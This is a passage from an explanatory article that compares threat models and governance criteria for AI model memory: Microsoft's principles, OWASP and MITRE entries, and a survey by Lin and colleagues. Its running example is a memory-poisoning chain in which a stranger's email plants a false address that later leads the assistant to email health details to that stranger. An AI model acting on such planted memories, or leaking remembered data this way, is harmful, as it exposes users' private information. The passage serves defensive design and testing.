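2. Enforce access and isolation with ordinary software, because instructions to a model are not a reliable boundary.
3. Treat recall as a risk decision, and check each memory again for relevance, freshness and tampering.
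4. Give security teams a record of what changed, when, why and from where, and of attempts to gain access.
5. Let users see how memory shapes their experience, and let them review, edit and delete it.

These principles give a developer several chances to catch M3. Software following them would record that the address came from a stranger, check whether the user wanted it saved, and check it again before using it. Microsoft also describes a hypothetical attack chain with a delay, in which a shared document leads to the theft of a user's schedule.

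The five principles protect M2 less well because none of them covers who will read the reply. Isolation would stop a colleague from recalling it, and a relevance check might keep it out of a letter about renewing a lease. But if the user asks for a letter explaining why she would find a move stressful, M2 is relevant, recent and untampered, it belongs to her, and she can see it in her memory list. It could pass every check even if she doesn't want her landlord to know it.

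The principles also cover recovery only briefly. Microsoft wants records that let a team expire memories safely during an incident, but the principles don't mention summaries made from a bad memory or how to restore a clean state. They are also too general to test as written. A developer would first have to turn "Establish intent" into a rule, such as that the software saves nothing from outside mail until the user approves it. This level of detail is reasonable for a design guide, which is how Microsoft presents the principles, but a product team can't cite them as evidence that its memory is secure.

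| Published model | Hostile content coming in | Remembered data going out | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP ASI06 | Yes | Partly | Covers delayed effects and leaks between customers, but starts from an adversary |
| OWASP LLM02:2025 | Partly | Partly | Includes accidental leaks and injection, but not persistent memory |
| MITRE AML.T0080 | Yes | No | Covers changing an agent's context; data theft needs another technique |
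| Private computing, judged on the sealed server alone | No | Partly | Keeps the operator out, but the model still reads M3 and can send M2 to the wrong person |
| Microsoft's five principles | Yes | Partly | Cover source, isolation and recall, but not whether a recipient should have the information |

The OWASP and MITRE entries are parts of longer lists, so it is reasonable for each to be narrow. A "No" or "Partly" in those rows shows what a developer who cites the entry still has to add.

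### The memory lifecycle framework

The fullest framework is in the survey by Lin and colleagues, revised in November 2026. They divide the life of a memory into six phases: write, store, retrieve, execute, share and propagate, and forget and roll back. They also name four objectives: integrity, confidentiality, availability and governance. The first three have their usual meanings. Governance means accountable control over what enters memory, what the software derives from it, who has access, and how recovery and deletion work.

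A reviewer can turn this into a grid of 24 cells, one for each combination of phase and objective. M3 belongs under integrity at the write phase. The landlord letter is a confidentiality failure at the execute phase, when the model acts on what it has recalled. A filter so strict that it drops the user's real flight confirmation harms availability. One event, such as restoring an old snapshot, can fall into several cells because the objectives overlap.

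The survey also gives five criteria for judging a memory system. Before applying them, an evaluator has to declare which summaries, indexes, logs, snapshots and cached plans count as part of the system. Otherwise a developer could pass by leaving out copies that would fail. Below, *M*(*t*) stands for everything in the declared system at time *t*, and *m* for a single entry.

Write authorization requires that every entry have an authenticated source and that the policy in force at the time allowed the write:

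for every *m* in *M*(*t*): source(*m*) exists, and authorized(source(*m*), *m*, time written) = 1

M3 can meet this criterion. If the policy lets the assistant save contact details from incoming mail, and the software correctly records the stranger as the source, the write is authorized even though the address is false. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the check is only as good as the policy, and that acting on a stored value also requires checking its factual basis and the permission to act.

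Provenance visibility requires that an authorized auditor be able to look up where each entry came from, including every earlier memory it depends on:

for every *m* in *M*(*t*): queryable(*m*) and lineage complete(*m*)

Other people may see a shortened record, since a full history could reveal private facts. The record also doesn't have to keep the text of a source the user has deleted. For M3, an auditor would need to be able to trace the address back to the stranger's email, even if the assistant had since merged the address into a summary.

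Principal-scoped retrieval requires that a search return only entries that the person asking may see. If *R*(*q*, *π*, *M*(*t*)) is what the search returns when principal *π* makes query *q*, then:

for every *q* and *π*: *R*(*q*, *π*, *M*(*t*)) ⊆ {*m* in *M*(*t*) : *π* is in scope(*m*)}

Like other ownership checks, this check keeps M2 from the colleague who asks about team travel but doesn't stop the landlord letter. The formula applies to entries as the search returns them, so a summary made from several entries needs a separate check before release. The survey distinguishes permission to retrieve a memory from whether disclosing it is appropriate.

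Rollbackability requires that the developer be able to restore an earlier state without undoing later deletions or changes of access:

for every permitted recovery point *t*₀: *L*(rollback(*M*(*t*), *t*₀)) = *P*(*L*(*M*(*t*₀)))

*L* selects the live memories, meaning those the assistant can use, and *P* applies the current deletions and permissions. For the example assistant, this rule keeps M2 out of a restored snapshot, but it doesn't cover email that has already been sent.

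Verified forgetting sets a limit on how often a deleted item may resurface. For each item *X* that someone has asked to delete:

Pr[a probe *q* exposes *X* after deletion] ≤ *ε*

The evaluator chooses *ε*, the types of question and the places to look before the test begins. With *ε* at 5%, the test needs 59 independent probes that expose nothing, and the result covers only the types of probe used. The evaluator also has to show that, before deletion, M2 was in the store or the probes could find it, because otherwise a system that had never saved M2 would appear to have forgotten it.

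A system passes only if all five criteria hold together:

VMG = write authorization ∧ provenance visibility ∧ principal-scoped retrieval ∧ rollbackability ∧ verified forgetting

VMG stands for verifiable memory governance. To rule out an assistant that passes by remembering almost nothing, Lin and colleagues add a condition on usefulness:

*U* ≥ *u*(min) > *U*(no memory)

*U* is the assistant's score on permitted tasks that depend on memory, *U*(no memory) is its score with memory switched off, and *u*(min) is a pass mark fixed in advance. If the assistant can complete 20 of 100 such tasks without memory, a pass mark of 20 is too low to show that memory still works.

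### Testing a change of access

Lin and colleagues also propose a test for what happens when permissions change. For the office version of the example assistant, the test could use a shared note about a confidential company trip. The tester would make three copies of the same history. A colleague keeps access to the note in the first, loses it in the second, and loses it but later regains it in the third. The tester would then ask for the same travel plan in each copy and see whether the copies first differ in what the search returns, what reaches the model, or what the assistant discloses or does.

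After the colleague loses access, the note should no longer affect his plan. When he regains access, the assistant should use the note again, but it may keep refusing to because it remembers the earlier refusal. A developer who checked only for leaks would count that refusal as a success.

This framework meets most of the seven checks. It covers unintended disclosure, delayed effects, chains across phases and recovery, and it states its requirements precisely enough to test. The main omission is that its five criteria govern what memory holds and returns, but not what the assistant may send. A developer still needs a rule for sending, such as the reader label that keeps M2 out of the landlord letter.

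Seven of the survey's eight authors list an affiliation with MemTensor, a Shanghai company that builds memory systems. They compare 13 surveys and give only their own full marks on all three measures. They also compare the published descriptions of two memory systems, and find that MemOS's description includes provenance, versions, access scopes and rollback, while Mem0's doesn't specify a procedure for authorizing writes or rolling back. They disclose that MemOS shares authors with the survey, and say its features still need testing against the criteria.

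Anyone can check the formulas, so the shared authorship doesn't make the criteria wrong. But the criteria favour systems with detailed records and snapshots. A product that keeps ten short facts, all visible to the user and with no derived copies, might achieve the same protection with a much simpler system.

### Marking a one-page model

Suppose the developer of the example assistant writes a one-page threat model and gives it to a reviewer. The table shows what the draft contains for each check and how the reviewer might mark it.

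| Check | Draft | Mark and reason |
|---|---|---|
| Stores and copies | "Saved memories, past chats and the search index" | Incomplete: no summaries, saved procedures, logs or backups |
| Writers and readers | "The user, our staff, people who email her, people she emails, and website owners" | Incomplete: search companies and tool operators also receive data |
| Harm without an attacker | "The assistant may mention her health in an email that doesn't need it" | Pass: covers the landlord letter |
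| Delayed effects | "A false memory may do harm in any later conversation" | Pass: covers the weeks between the notice and the cancelled flight |
| Chains | "A hostile email may plant a memory. The assistant may email private data to the wrong person." | Fail: both halves are there, but M3 never leads to M2 |
| Testable property | "The assistant protects private memories and ignores malicious content" | Fail: no result would clearly contradict it |
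| Recovery | "The user can delete any memory" | Fail: leaves derived copies in place and does nothing about data already sent |

The developer can repair the chain with one sentence: "If the assistant saves a false address from a stranger's email, it can later send the stranger an email containing health information." The recovery line should explain how the developer will trace M3, remove everything made from it and tell the user what information was sent out.

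For the property, the developer could write: "The assistant sends an email only if the user typed or approved every recipient's address, and only if every recipient may read every remembered detail in it." A tester can try to break this rule with the false notice and the landlord letter, and one forbidden email on the test server would show that the property doesn't hold. The draft should also specify that text from a pre-filled link doesn't count as typed.

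This property doesn't cover the user writing to the false desk herself, so the draft needs a second one: "Whenever the assistant shows a contact detail it learned from outside mail or a web page, it also shows the source."
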